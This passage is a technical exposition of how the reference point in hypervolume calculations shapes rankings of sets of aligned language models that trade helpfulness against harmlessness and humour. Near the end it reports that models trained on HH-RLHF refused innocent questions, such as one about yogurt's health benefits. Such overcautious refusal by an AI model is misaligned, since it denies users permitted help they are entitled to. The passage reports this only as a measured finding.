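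Their argument compares the rectangle that a missing model would add with the smallest rectangle in the set. Let H and S be the differences in helpfulness and harmlessness between the two outermost models. The widths of the middle models' rectangles add up to at most H, and the heights to at most S, so the smallest rectangle has an area of at most HS/(n − 2)².

Suppose the set has a hole where a new model would add a larger rectangle than the smallest one in the set. The developer could then raise the hypervolume by removing the model with the smallest rectangle and putting one in the hole. A hypervolume-optimal set can't be improved this way, so it has no such hole.

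Rescaling both ranges to run from 0 to 1 leaves the optimal models unchanged. An extra model placed in any gap between neighbouring models would then add at most 1/(n − 2)² to the hypervolume, so the shorter side of the rectangle it adds is at most 1/(n − 2). For any trade-off a user wants between the outermost models, some model is therefore at least as good on one objective and falls short on the other by at most 1/(n − 2) of the range. With eleven models, that is a ninth of the range. This bound is a worst case over all possible fronts. In the example with five models, the bound is 0.333 and the actual shortfall was 0.130.

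Bringmann and Friedrich (2010) proved that when closeness to the front is measured by differences in scores, a hypervolume-optimal set of n models has a guarantee within a factor of n/(n − 2) of the best possible. For eleven models, the factor is about 1.22.

### Where the guarantee is weaker

Closeness to the front can also be measured as a ratio. A set of models has an *approximation ratio* of α if, for every point (h, s) on the front, some model in the set scores at least h/α on helpfulness and s/α on safety. With a ratio of 1.05, every point on the front has a model that falls short of it by at most about 5% on each objective. The ratio requires positive scores.

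Let R_h be the highest helpfulness on the front divided by the lowest, and R_s the same for harmlessness. If a developer chooses the n models purely for closeness, the ratio on the most difficult front is the n-th root of the smaller of R_h and R_s. For hypervolume-optimal sets with more than four models and a low enough reference point, Bringmann and Friedrich proved an upper limit of

1 + (√R_h + √R_s) / (n − 4)

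Both expressions approach 1 at the same rate as n grows, but the second can be much larger when n is small. If both scores run from 1 to 100, a set of 100 models can guarantee a ratio of 1.05, while the upper limit for hypervolume-optimal sets is 1.21. With eleven models the figures are 1.52 and 3.86, so the guarantee is weak for sets of the size that Lee and colleagues tested. A particular hypervolume-optimal set may have a ratio well below the upper limit.

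With a single model, maximizing hypervolume can give a poor placement. Bringmann and Friedrich consider a front that follows s = 1/h up to h = 100, except for a tiny corner near the safe end that sticks out to (h, s) = (1 + ε, 1). With the reference point at (0, 0), every model on the curve dominates an area of exactly 1, and the model at the corner dominates 1 + ε. The corner model therefore has the highest hypervolume, however small ε is, but it gives a user who wants the most helpful model only about a hundredth of the available helpfulness. A model at (10, 0.1) would have been within a factor of 10 of the maximum on both objectives.

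*Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* compares hypervolume-optimal sets with the sets that have the best approximation ratio, when both must include the two ends of the front. These sets are identical on two common front shapes, straight lines and curves of the form s = c/h. On the curves, each model is more helpful than the last by a constant factor, which is 1.62 for c = 200 and twelve models. The gaps along the curve are then very uneven, with the widest about eight times the narrowest. No other set of twelve that includes both ends has a better ratio, though, so judging this set by its evenness would underrate it.

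On a quarter circle with both scores between 1 and 2, twelve hypervolume-optimal models have a ratio of 1.025, and the best possible is 1.021. If helpfulness instead runs from 1 to 201, the ratios are 1.038 and 1.030. The gap becomes large on fronts that bend inwards when one objective has a much longer range than the other. In the numerical tests, it appeared to grow without limit as the range lengthened, and it remained large even with more models. This happens because stretching a range from 1 to 2 into 1 to 201 changes which models are close in ratio, but the hypervolume-optimal models keep their relative positions under rescaling, as described earlier.

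Which guarantee matters depends on what the scores mean. Rewards from models trained with the Bradley–Terry method have no natural zero, since adding the same constant to every reward leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. Ratios of these rewards are meaningless, so the relevant guarantee is the stronger one, about differences. Ratios make sense for a quantity with a true zero, such as the share of requests that a model answers usefully. For such quantities, *The Logarithmic Hypervolume Indicator* introduces a version of hypervolume that is equivalent to taking the logarithm of each score before calculating the area, and that achieves a nearly optimal approximation ratio.

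All these guarantees cover sets that maximise hypervolume, which published model sets rarely do. The swap argument still gives a weaker bound for a set that comes close. If both ranges run from 0 to 1 and the hypervolume of a set of n models is ε below the maximum, a model placed in any hole can add at most ε + 1/(n − 2)². The largest possible shortfall is the square root of this bound, so for eleven models it rises from 0.11 at the maximum to 0.15 when ε = 0.01. But an analyst needs to know the maximum to use this bound, and the maximum depends on the unknown true front. A high score alone therefore doesn't guarantee that every user has a suitable model nearby.

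## The reference point and the models at the ends of the front

The reference point determines how far apart the two outermost models in a hypervolume-optimal set are. In this section the front runs from 0 to 1 on both objectives, so the nadir is (0, 0). The reference point is (−c, −c), where c is its distance below the nadir on each objective, as a fraction of the range.

### How the end models gain area

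The safest model has only one neighbour, so its rectangle extends to the reference point on the other side. Its contribution is (h₁ + c)(s₁ − s₂), and that of the most helpful model is (hₙ − hₙ₋₁)(sₙ + c). If the safest model is at the end of the front, (0, 1), its contribution is c(1 − s₂), which is zero when the reference point is at the nadir and grows in proportion to c, without limit. The contributions of the middle models don't depend on c.

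For a whole set with no negative scores, lowering the reference point from the nadir to (−c, −c) adds three pieces of area: a strip of width c on the left, as tall as the best safety score; a strip of height c along the bottom, as wide as the best helpfulness score; and a square in the corner. So

HV(c) = HV(0) + c × (best h + best s) + c²

The last term is the same for every set. The middle term adds c times the sum of the set's two best scores, whichever models achieve them. The wide and narrow sets on the straight front had hypervolumes of 0.33 and 0.37 at c = 0, and their best scores sum to 1.8 and 1.4. The two sets tie at c = 0.1, and the wide set has the larger hypervolume for any larger c.

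If the reference point is at (−a, −b) instead, the added area is a × (best s) + b × (best h) + ab. Lowering the helpfulness coordinate therefore raises the score most for the set with the safest model, because that model's rectangle gets longer along the helpfulness axis. An analyst can also place the reference point above the nadir, for example to set a minimum standard of safety, and then some models on the front add nothing to the score.

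### A threshold for straight fronts

Suppose n models are evenly spaced from end to end on the front h + s = 1, with gaps of g = 1/(n − 1). The safest model's own rectangle is c wide and g high. Moving the model inwards by a small distance d makes the rectangle c + d wide and g − d high, which changes its area by

d(g − c) − d²

If c is smaller than g, a small enough move increases the area, so the set wasn't optimal. If c is at least g, every such move reduces it. The reference point acts like one more neighbour beyond the end of the front, and the end model stays put only if this neighbour is at least one ordinary gap away. Both ends therefore belong to the hypervolume-optimal set when

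c ≥ 1/(n − 1)

*Optimal µ-Distributions for the Hypervolume Indicator for Problems With Linear Bi-Objective Fronts* (Brockhoff, 2010) proves this for every straight front and gives a formula for the one optimal set that each reference point produces. An earlier bound by Auger and colleagues guaranteed that the optimal set includes the ends of the front only when the reference point was more than a full range below the nadir. A set of two models needs that distance, but larger sets need much less.

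| Number of models | Smallest c that keeps both ends |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 |
| 11 | 0.10 |
| 101 | 0.01 |

Below the threshold, the models in the optimal set are still evenly spaced but lie closer to the centre of the front. With four models and the reference point at the nadir, the helpfulness scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At c = 0.1 they are 0.14, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.86. At c = 1/3 they are 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, and they stay the same if the reference point moves further away.

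An asymmetric reference point skews the best set toward one end of the front. With the reference point at (−0.25, 0), the best four models have helpfulness 0, 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, so the set includes the safest possible model but not the most helpful one. An analyst who sets the two coordinates by different conventions could skew a comparison this way without noticing.

The common rules of thumb don't account for the number of models. A margin of 1% of the range is enough for 101 models on a straight front, but far too small for five. Lee and colleagues' margin of a tenth of the range happens to be just enough for their eleven settings, provided the front is straight and the worst scores in the comparison are those at the front's nadir.

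*Hypervolume-based column-and-constraint generation for bi-objective two-stage robust mixed-integer programs* (2026) describes the usual reference point as the nadir or a slight relaxation of it, such as 1.1 times the nadir when objectives are minimised. Multiplying can fail when higher scores are better. For the front from (0.2, 0.9) to (0.9, 0.3), the nadir is (0.2, 0.3) and 1.1 times the nadir is (0.22, 0.33). This point is above the nadir on both scores, so neither end model adds to the hypervolume. Subtracting a share of each score's range from the nadir avoids this problem.

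### Fronts that never keep their ends

On some fronts, no finite reference point is far enough away. Auger and colleagues proved this for objectives to be minimised. With higher scores better, their theorem covers two cases:

- If the steepness of the front falls to zero at the safest end, no hypervolume-optimal set contains the safest model.
- If the steepness grows without limit at the most helpful end, no hypervolume-optimal set contains the most helpful model.

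In both cases, the last gains on one objective require disproportionately large losses on the other. This happens at both ends of the quarter circle h² + s² = 1, where raising safety from 0.99 to 1 lowers helpfulness from about 0.14 to 0. A developer might see such a front if the only way to eliminate the last few unsafe answers were to refuse whole classes of innocent requests.

The safest model drops out because moving it slightly from (0, 1) towards helpfulness enlarges its rectangle. On the circle, a move of a small distance d lowers safety by only about d²/2. The rectangle gains an area of about d(1 − s₂) and loses about cd²/2. Halving d halves the gain but quarters the loss, so for any c the gain exceeds the loss when d is small enough.

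The move gets smaller as the reference point recedes. Positions on the quarter circle are easiest to give as angles from the safest model, with h = sin θ and s = cos θ. If the next model stays at 30 degrees, the best position for the safest model in the set is as follows:

| c | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.965 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.994 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.9999 |

With a distant reference point, the missing end hardly matters, but at c = 0.1, a typical choice, the safest model in the set falls short of the maximum by 3.5% of the range, which could matter to a hospital. In their later paper, Auger and colleagues consider the theorem less restrictive in practice when a set has many points, since some will lie close to the end anyway. They warn that with few points, a reference point too close to the nadir can greatly change the optimal set. They also proved that on smooth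 fronts with a finite, non-zero slope throughout, any reference point strictly below the nadir on both objectives keeps both ends once the set is large enough, though their proof doesn't show how large it must be.

The set of models that maximizes the hypervolume can also include the model at one end of a front but not the other. On s = 1 − h², the steepness is zero at the safest end, so the set never includes the safest model. With two or more models, the set is certain to include the most helpful one if the safety coordinate of the reference point is more than 2 below the nadir, or twice the full range. The earlier calculations on this front assumed that both end models were included.

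The bound depends heavily on which way the front bends. The arc (1 − h)² + (1 − s)² = 1 is also a quarter circle, but it bends inwards, so the last gains in safety reduce helpfulness very little. Auger and colleagues' bound for this shape is only 0.18 below the nadir, again for any set of two or more models. Published results for "circular" fronts often concern this inward arc, because most standard test problems are minimised.

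### Three even sets, three winners

The effect on rankings is clearest when the sets differ only in extent. Take three sets of four models on the quarter circle h² + s² = 1, all with equal gaps:

| Set | Angles (degrees) | Hypervolume at c = 0 | Best h + best s | Furthest any user is from a model (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0, 30, 60, 90 | 0.616 | 2.000 | 15 |
| K | 18, 36, 54, 72 | 0.693 | 1.902 | 18 |
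| M | 11.25, 33.75, 56.25, 78.75 | 0.673 | 1.962 | 11.25 |

U spans the whole front. K's outermost models are as far from the ends of the front as they are from their neighbors, and M's are half as far from the ends as from their neighbors. Those half-gaps make M the best placement when demand is unknown. Spacing is zero for all three sets, so it can't distinguish them.

Any of the three can have the largest hypervolume, depending on c. K has the largest when c is below about 0.33, M from there to about 1.50, and U above that. These thresholds follow from the formula for HV(c). For instance, K leads M by 0.020 at c = 0, and M gains 0.059 on K for each unit of c, so M overtakes K at 0.020/0.059, or about 0.33.

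K does well when the reference point is near the nadir because it is close to the four-model set with the highest hypervolume. At c = 0.1, the models in that optimal set are at about 19, 37, 53 and 71 degrees. Even at c = 1.75, where U scores higher than the other two, the optimal models are at about 5, 33, 57 and 85 degrees, still short of the ends.

The margin c at which one set overtakes another also depends on the shape of the front. On the straight front, the corresponding sets have helpfulness scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for U, 0.2 to 0.8 for K and 0.125 to 0.875 for M. M overtakes K at c = 0.06, and U overtakes M at c = 0.23. At c = 0.3, U comes first on the straight front but last on the quarter circle. An analyst who doesn't know the shape of the front can't tell how much the indicator rewards extent at a given margin.

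### When a poor entrant decides the winner

Many analysts set c by the same rule as Lee and colleagues instead of choosing it themselves. The rule takes the worst score of any method and subtracts a tenth of the range. Under this rule, one slightly poor entrant was enough to reverse the ranking of the wide and narrow sets. With U, K and M, a poor enough entrant can change the winner twice.

With only the three sets, the lowest score is 0 and the highest is 1, so c = 0.1. An entrant that scores −0.5 on both objectives extends the range to 1.5 and moves the reference point to −0.5 − 0.15 = −0.65. An entrant that scores −1.5 on both moves it to −1.75.

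| Extra entrant | c | U | K | M | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.826 | 0.894 | 0.880 | K |
| (−0.5, −0.5) | 0.65 | 2.339 | 2.352 | 2.371 | M |
| (−1.5, −1.5) | 1.75 | 7.179 | 7.085 | 7.169 | U |

Every model in the three sets dominates both entrants, so no user would choose either of them. Any entrant below about −0.21 on both objectives puts M ahead of K, and one below about −1.27 puts U first. Rewards from a reward model have no lower limit, so a single failed training run could change the ranking in this way.

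The percentage leads also shrink as the reference point moves farther away, because every score contains the same c². K leads M by 1.6% in the top row, while U leads M by 0.14% in the bottom row. Percentage gains in hypervolume are therefore not comparable between papers that use different reference points.

An entrant that fails on only one objective causes a different distortion. On the straight front, a cautious set with helpfulness 0, 0.2 and 0.4 and a permissive set with helpfulness 0.6, 0.8 and 1 are mirror images, and both score 0.43 under the tenth-of-the-range rule. If a method then enters with a single model that has a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety of −1, the reference point's safety coordinate drops to −1.2 and its helpfulness coordinate stays at −0.1. The cautious set now scores 0.98 and the permissive set 1.64. A very unsafe entrant thus favours the permissive method, because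 a lower safety coordinate raises the reward for maximum helpfulness.

Current work still has this dependence. For each dataset, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) sets the reference point at the largest value observed across all methods, plus a small margin of 0.05. Larger values are worse, so the reference point depends on the worst method.

Basing the reference point on the good methods alone creates the opposite problem. Tang, Liang and Li (2026), in *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems*, compared four search algorithms on problems with up to 5,000 variables. They note that when performance differs widely, the weaker algorithms' solutions can all fall outside the region that the reference point defines, so only the best algorithm scores above zero. They instead generate random solutions,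 keep the undominated ones, and apply the tenth-of-the-range rule to those. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses the same method. Adding or removing an algorithm then doesn't move the reference point. But random solutions are usually much worse than optimised ones, so this reference point is likely to be far away and to favour sets with a wide reach.

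Other researchers fix the point in advance. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with Conditional Computation* (2025) uses the same reference point for all methods on each problem. For a travelling-salesman problem with two objectives to minimize, the point is (20, 20) with 20 cities and (85, 85) with 150. *Efficient Pareto Manifold Learning with Low-Rank Structure* (2024) uses zero wherever the objectives are accuracies, because no accuracy can be lower. In one of its datasets, an objective is a prediction error, which has no worst possible value, so the paper uses 0.5, close to the largest error observed in the experiment.

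A reference point at a natural floor protects against poor entrants, but it can be far from the front. If accuracies along a front run from 0.7 to 0.9 on both objectives, a reference point at zero is 3.5 ranges below the nadir. On a quarter-circle front, that is well inside the region where U wins. A fixed reference point therefore keeps rankings from depending on other methods, but it doesn't settle how much to reward extent.

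### Equal contributions as a standard of fairness

In *How to Specify a Reference Point in Hypervolume Calculation* (2018), Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues proposed a rule for where to place the reference point. They found no agreed convention. For one test problem with a straight front, published studies had placed the point at the nadir or 1%, 10%, 40% or 100% beyond it.

Their rule starts from two assumptions about a set that covers a whole straight front evenly. Such a set should have a large hypervolume, and its members should make similar contributions, so that no single one dominates the result or barely affects it. With n models and gaps of g = 1/(n − 1), each middle model contributes g × g and each end model contributes c × g. These are equal when

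c = 1/(n − 1)

This is also the smallest distance at which the even set is optimal, so both assumptions lead to the same reference point. For five models, that point is 0.25 below the nadir. At c = 0.1, an end model contributes 40% as much as a middle one. At c = 0.5, it contributes twice as much.

The same group's *Reference Point Specification in Hypervolume Calculation for Fair Comparison and Efficient Search* (2017) shows the effect of removing one model from the even set of five. At c = 0.25, the hypervolume falls by the same amount whichever model is missing. At c = 0.5, the sets that still have both ends score higher than those that have lost one. The paper recommends a more distant reference point only when there is a clear reason to think the ends matter more than the other models. Unlike the rules of thumb, this makes the analyst's preference explicit.

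The rule is an improvement for straight fronts because it accounts for the number of models. On curved fronts, its two assumptions conflict. For U, K and M, the recommended distance is 1/3, almost exactly where M overtakes K. K and M score 1.438 each and U scores 1.394, so U, the end-to-end set that the rule is meant to reward, comes last. U's end models contribute 0.045 each, about a quarter of the 0.183 from each middle model. The end and middle models would contribute equally at c = 1.37, but even there M has a higher hypervolume than U. The theorem on excluded ends shows that no reference point could make U the optimal set.

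Ishibuchi and colleagues found the same pattern with three objectives, on a front shaped like an eighth of a sphere that bulges outwards. They built seven sets of 91 solutions, ranging from clustered around the centre to concentrated along the edges, and scored each set with eleven reference points. At the recommended distance of 0.083, a set concentrated towards the centre scored highest. The set that covered the whole front evenly scored highest only at distances of 0.6 and above. They concluded that such fronts need special care.

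Their rule also requires the analyst to scale the scores between the front's best and worst values. If those values come from the models being compared, a poor but undominated model can change the scale, and the result again depends on which models are included. Dominated models don't affect the scale if the analyst discards them first.

In his 2024 talk *Fair Performance Comparison of Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms*, Ishibuchi described the rule as useful for linear fronts and recommended reporting results for several reference points. He showed two sets whose ranking reverses when the reference point moves from close to the front to far from it.

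With two objectives, a few reference points are enough to cover a whole range of them. The difference between two sets' hypervolumes is

difference at the nadir + a × (difference in best s) + b × (difference in best h)

The term ab cancels, so the difference changes linearly with each coordinate. If one set scores higher at all four corners of a rectangle of plausible reference points, it also scores higher at every point inside, as long as all the models lie above those reference points. If the ranking differs between corners, as it does for U, K and M between c = 0 and c = 2, it depends on how much the analyst values extent.

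### Selecting models one at a time

To compare sets of equal size, Ishibuchi suggests running each algorithm with its own best settings and then selecting the same number of solutions from all the solutions it examined. This can change the ranking. In one of his comparisons, an algorithm came last of four when he scored the standard final populations of 210 solutions, but first when he selected 210 from all the solutions examined.

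The selection usually relies on hypervolume, so it also depends on the reference point. Finding the best subset takes a lot of computation, and a common shortcut is *greedy selection*, which picks the solution with the largest hypervolume, then repeatedly adds the one that increases the total most, without revising earlier choices.

The thresholds for optimal sets don't carry over to greedy selection. On the straight front with c = 0.25, the recommended distance for five models, greedy selection first picks the model with the largest hypervolume, which is at h = 0.5. On the safer side, the model that then adds the most hypervolume is the one that maximises (h + 0.25)(0.5 − h), at h = 0.125. The third pick is its mirror image at 0.875, and the last two are halfway between neighbouring picks, at 0.3125 and 0.6875. The five models are evenly spaced, but the outermost two are an eighth of the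 range from the ends, while the optimal set has models at 0, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1. Greedy selection finds the optimal set only if c is at least 0.5, twice the recommended distance.

Greedy selection does worse with four models. At the recommended distance of 1/3, it picks the model at 0.5, then those at 0.083 and 0.917, and finally the one at either 0.292 or 0.708. This leaves one gap twice as wide as the other two, although the optimal set for the same reference point is evenly spaced. The centre model, which greedy selection picks first, belongs in the optimal set of one or three models but not in the optimal set of four.

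*Reference Point Specification in Greedy Inclusion Hypervolume-based Subset Selection* (2025) studies this problem, noting that earlier research had concentrated on optimal sets. It tests a wide range of reference points to find which ones give the most uniform selections, using two-objective fronts that are straight, curved in either direction or broken into pieces, with up to 210 selected points. An analyst who uses greedy selection before a comparison therefore has two reference points to report, one for choosing the models and one for scoring them. A poor reference point for choosing the models can exclude a method's safest model before scoring.

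## Three or more objectives, and objectives that overlap

Tests of aligned models often add a third objective, such as humour, so the hypervolume becomes a volume instead of an area. On a straight front with two objectives, the hypervolume-optimal set is evenly spaced. Shang and colleagues found that this usually doesn't hold for flat fronts with three objectives.

With three objectives, researchers have derived exact optimal sets only for certain fronts made of straight lines. For most other fronts, they have to search for good sets by computer. *An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (2020) does this for hypervolume and eight other indicators on eight fronts.

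### What counts as even on a flat front

Let u stand for humour, and let all three scores run from 0 to 1 along the front. There are two basic flat shapes:

- The *triangular front* is h + s + u = 1. Its corners are specialists. The most helpful model, at (1, 0, 0), has the worst harmlessness and the worst humour on the front.
- The *inverted triangular front* is h + s + u = 2, with no score above 1. Each corner is best on two objectives and worst on the third, such as (0, 1, 1) for a model that is as safe and as funny as possible but no help.

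The two names swap in papers that minimise their objectives.

The usual even set on a triangular front is a lattice, which comes from Das and Dennis's later method. The lattice divides each side of the triangle into H equal steps and has a model at every point whose scores are all multiples of 1/H. This takes (H + 1)(H + 2)/2 models. For H = 3 there are ten: three at the corners, six along the sides and one in the centre. Turning the lattice upside down gives the even set for the inverted front.

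### Better than even, by a little

Shang and colleagues placed the reference point 1/H below the nadir on each objective, where all the lattice models contribute equally. They then looked for better sets with an evolutionary algorithm that tries to increase the hypervolume. For each H from 1 to 10, they ran it 100 times for 10,000 generations and kept the best result.

| H | Models | Triangular: lattice | Triangular: best found | Inverted: lattice | Inverted: best found |
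|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1.2500 | 1.2500 | 2.8750 | 2.8750 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.7407 | 0.7422 | 2.0000 | 2.0019 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.5469 | 0.5483 | 1.6406 | 1.6421 |
| 7 | 36 | 0.3499 | 0.3515 | 1.2478 | 1.2493 |
| 10 | 66 | 0.2860 | 0.2872 | 1.1110 | 1.1122 |

The search found nothing better than the lattice for three or six models, but for ten or more it always found a less even set with a larger hypervolume. It may have missed sets with larger hypervolumes still, but one better set is enough to prove that the lattice isn't optimal at those sizes.

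The lattice loses less than half a percent on the triangular front and about a tenth of a percent on the inverted one. As with two objectives, this loss matters only when comparing methods that are almost tied.

Ishibuchi and colleagues use equal contributions to the hypervolume as a standard of fairness. The set with the largest hypervolume meets this standard on a straight front with two objectives, but the best ten-model set on the triangular front does not, because its outer models contribute more than the inner one.

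The lattice is still *locally optimal*, which means that replacing any one of its models with another model on the front lowers the hypervolume. To prove this, Shang and colleagues added an extra model at an arbitrary point on the front and showed that it always contributes less than any of the others, so removing one of the others instead of the extra model would leave a lower hypervolume. For example, an extra model in the centre of one of the lattice's small triangles contributes 30% or 37% of what a lattice model contributed before the addition, depending on which way the triangle points. Its nearest neighbours still contribute 56% or 67%.

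A better set requires moving several models at once. When Shang and colleagues started their algorithm from the lattice, it found no improvement, because it replaces only one model at a time.

### When evenness survives

Shang and colleagues also studied fronts made of lines, where an evenly spaced set is sometimes still optimal. For example, if humour is constant along a straight front, the even set remains optimal because the volume is the two-objective area multiplied by a fixed height.

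The models can also lie along two sides of the triangular front, which meet at the most helpful model. Helpfulness trades off against harmlessness on one side, where humour stays at 0, and against humour on the other, where harmlessness stays at 0. A cut at u = 0 splits the volume into two parts, each of which depends only on the models on one side. Each part is largest when the models on its side are evenly spaced, provided the reference point is far enough away. The same argument works for all three sides together.

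When two sides of the inverted front meet at (0, 1, 1), the volume a model adds on one side also depends on the models on the other, so no such cut exists. Shang and colleagues proved that even spacing isn't optimal there for more than three models. In their searches, the models were sparse near the meeting point and became denser towards the far ends.

They admit that fronts made only of lines rarely occur in practice. The results matter mainly because they show that a distant reference point can move the optimal models on a triangular front to its sides.

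### Two scores that rise together

Evenness can also fail on a single straight line. Suppose an evaluator scores helpfulness with two reward models that agree completely, and harmlessness with one. The front is then the line (t, t, 1 − t), where t is helpfulness. Shang and colleagues used this front as an example, with the reference point at −0.5 on each axis and three models, two of them at the ends (t = 0 and t = 1).

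The middle model covers a square of side t + 0.5 in the plane of the two helpfulness scores. The safest model already covers a square of side 0.5. The middle model's lead in harmlessness over the most helpful model is 1 − t, so it adds

((t + 0.5)² − 0.5²)(1 − t) = t − t³

This is 0.375 at the even position, t = 0.5, and 0.384 at t = 0.6. The model adds most at t = 1/√3, or about 0.577, where the derivative, 1 − 3t², is zero. With only one helpfulness score, the best position would be t = 0.5. The duplicate score therefore moves the middle model's best position towards helpfulness, although it contains no new information.

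The shift is larger if the other two models can move as well. The hypervolume of three models at t₁ < t₂ < t₃ is

(t₁ + 0.5)²(t₂ − t₁) + (t₂ + 0.5)²(t₃ − t₂) + (t₃ + 0.5)²(1.5 − t₃)

The hypervolume is largest at t = 0.28, 0.67 and 1, where it is 1.814, compared with 1.750 for the even set. The safest model in this optimal set has a harmlessness of only 0.72. With a single helpfulness score and the same reference point, the optimal set would include both ends of the front.

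Duplicating a score has the same effect as squaring its height above the reference point in a two-objective calculation. If the duplicated score is helpfulness, a gain in helpfulness counts for more when the model is already helpful. Two overlapping safety scores shift the weight toward safety instead. The best three models then have helpfulness 0, 0.33 and 0.72, and the most helpful model is left out.

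Overlap can also determine which method scores higher. In the earlier example of two mirror-image sets on the straight front, the cautious set has helpfulness values of 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the permissive set has 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Here the reference point is a tenth of the range below the nadir.

| Scores used | Cautious set | Permissive set |
|---|---|---|
| One for helpfulness, one for harmlessness | 0.430 | 0.430 |
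| Two for helpfulness, one for harmlessness | 0.195 | 0.381 |
| One for helpfulness, two for harmlessness | 0.381 | 0.195 |

Including the same score twice turns a tie in hypervolume into a lead of almost two to one. Moving the reference point two ranges below the nadir reduces the lead to 25% but doesn't remove it. Using two scores each for safety and helpfulness restores the tie, but in large sets it concentrates the optimal models towards the middle of the front.

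The application to language models is an inference from geometry. The effect would usually be weaker with real reward models, because they never agree completely. But an evaluator who adds a toxicity score to a harmlessness score to be thorough may unknowingly favour cautious methods. That breaks the requirement that a fair score favour no part of the front unless the analyst has said so.

### Detecting overlap

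Lee and colleagues measured conflict between objectives with a test that could also detect overlap. They took responses from a model that nobody had optimised for either objective, and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. Chance would give 50% agreement. Much lower agreement means the objectives conflict, and agreement near 100% would mean they overlap.

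| Objectives | Dataset | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit TL;DR | 43.6% |

None of these pairs overlaps. Lee and colleagues give no figure for harmlessness and humour. That pair seems the most likely to overlap, because their humour score rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations, and refusals are also brief.

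The published figures only loosely limit how often harmlessness and humour agree. On BeaverTails, the harmlessness score disagrees with the helpfulness score on 73.9% of response pairs, and the humour score does so on 64.4%. Both must therefore disagree with helpfulness on at least 38.3% of pairs, and on those they agree with each other. They can agree on at most 90.5% of all pairs. So harmlessness and humour could conflict mildly or overlap heavily. If they overlap heavily, a three-objective hypervolume counts the cautious end of the front almost twice.

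Two scores can conflict even when they have the same name. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on HH-RLHF refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, at settings that put most weight on harmlessness. The harmlessness score used in training rewarded these refusals, while a different harmlessness score penalised them.

Hypervolume uses each model's average scores, so agreement on single responses isn't enough to show that two scores overlap. An evaluator should also check whether the two averages rise and fall together across the model set. The evaluator can also recalculate the hypervolume without one of the scores. If the same models remain undominated but the ranking of the methods changes, the removed score was probably adding weight to one end of the front rather than measuring a new trade-off.

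### Where to put the reference point for 10 to 15 models

With two objectives, Ishibuchi and colleagues' rule puts the reference point 1/(n − 1) below the nadir, which is the gap between neighbouring models in an evenly spaced set. With more objectives, that gap is 1/H, so the rule becomes c = 1/H. The gap shrinks more slowly as models are added, because they have to fill a surface rather than a line. When n falls between two lattice sizes, the rule uses the largest lattice with no more than n models.

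| Number of models | c with 2 objectives | c with 3 | c with 4 | c with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 13 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Lee and colleagues test harmlessness, helpfulness and humour together at 13 preference vectors. For this setup, the rule gives a distance of a third of the range. They use a margin of a tenth, which is less than a third of the distance the rule gives.

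In the ten-model lattice on the triangular front, a model inside the front contributes (1/3)³, one on a side contributes (1/3)²c, and a specialist at a corner contributes (1/3)c². With a margin of c = 0.1, a side model contributes 30% as much as the central one and a specialist only 9%, so the safest, most helpful and funniest models would hardly affect the score. Lee and colleagues publish hypervolumes only for pairs of objectives, so this doesn't affect their figures, but it would affect anyone who applied the same margin to all three.

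The rule's recommended distance also changes abruptly, falling from 0.33 for 14 models to 0.25 for 15, so two papers that differ by one preference vector would use quite different reference points.

How much the reference point's distance matters depends on whether the front is triangular or inverted. Lowering the reference point's humour coordinate lengthens the box of every model that would be undominated if humour were ignored. On the triangular front, these are all the models on the side where humour is 0, while on the inverted front the only one is the corner with perfect helpfulness and harmlessness. A distant reference point therefore gives more weight to models along whole sides of the triangular front, but only to those at the corners of the inverted one.

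Ishibuchi and colleagues also ran their comparison of seven sets of 91 models on the two flat fronts. On the inverted front, the even set had the largest hypervolume at every distance they tried, from 0.01 to 1. On the triangular front, it scored highest only at 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, close to the recommended 0.083. A set concentrated towards the centre scored highest at the shorter distances, and sets concentrated towards the sides scored highest from 0.2 upwards.

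An evaluator of language models is unlikely to know which shape the front has. The front may also combine both, as in a car-design problem that Ishibuchi and colleagues studied, where half the front resembled one shape and half the other.

### Beyond three objectives

The choice of reference point matters more as objectives are added. On a triangular front with m objectives, a specialist in the even lattice contributes (cH)^(m−1) times as much as a model inside the front. If the reference point is twice as far away as the rule recommends, the specialist contributes twice as much as the inside model when there are two objectives, four times as much when there are three and 16 times as much when there are five.

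Ishibuchi and colleagues calculated the contributions of 1,001 evenly spaced models with five objectives, for which the recommended distance is 0.1. At a distance of 0.5, each specialist contributed 625 times as much as a model inside the front, and at 0.05 it contributed a sixteenth as much. On the inverted front, the corner models' contributions changed only in proportion to the distance: they were five times as large at 0.5 as at 0.1, and half as large at 0.05.

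They also searched for the best sets of 50 models with five objectives. On the triangular front, nearly all the models were close to the centre when the reference point was at the nadir, and none were when it was nine ranges below the nadir. Even on the inverted front, a distance of 0.1, which was enough with three objectives, was too short for the best set to cover the whole front. The rule gives a distance of 0.33 for 50 models and five objectives.

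In *Use of Two Reference Points in Hypervolume-Based Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms* (2018), Ishibuchi, Imada and colleagues say that choosing a reference point is difficult because the choice depends on the front's shape and curvature, the number of models and the number of objectives. They propose that search algorithms use two reference points, the nadir and a point far from the front. This helps an algorithm find a varied set, but it doesn't determine which of two finished sets an evaluator should rank higher.

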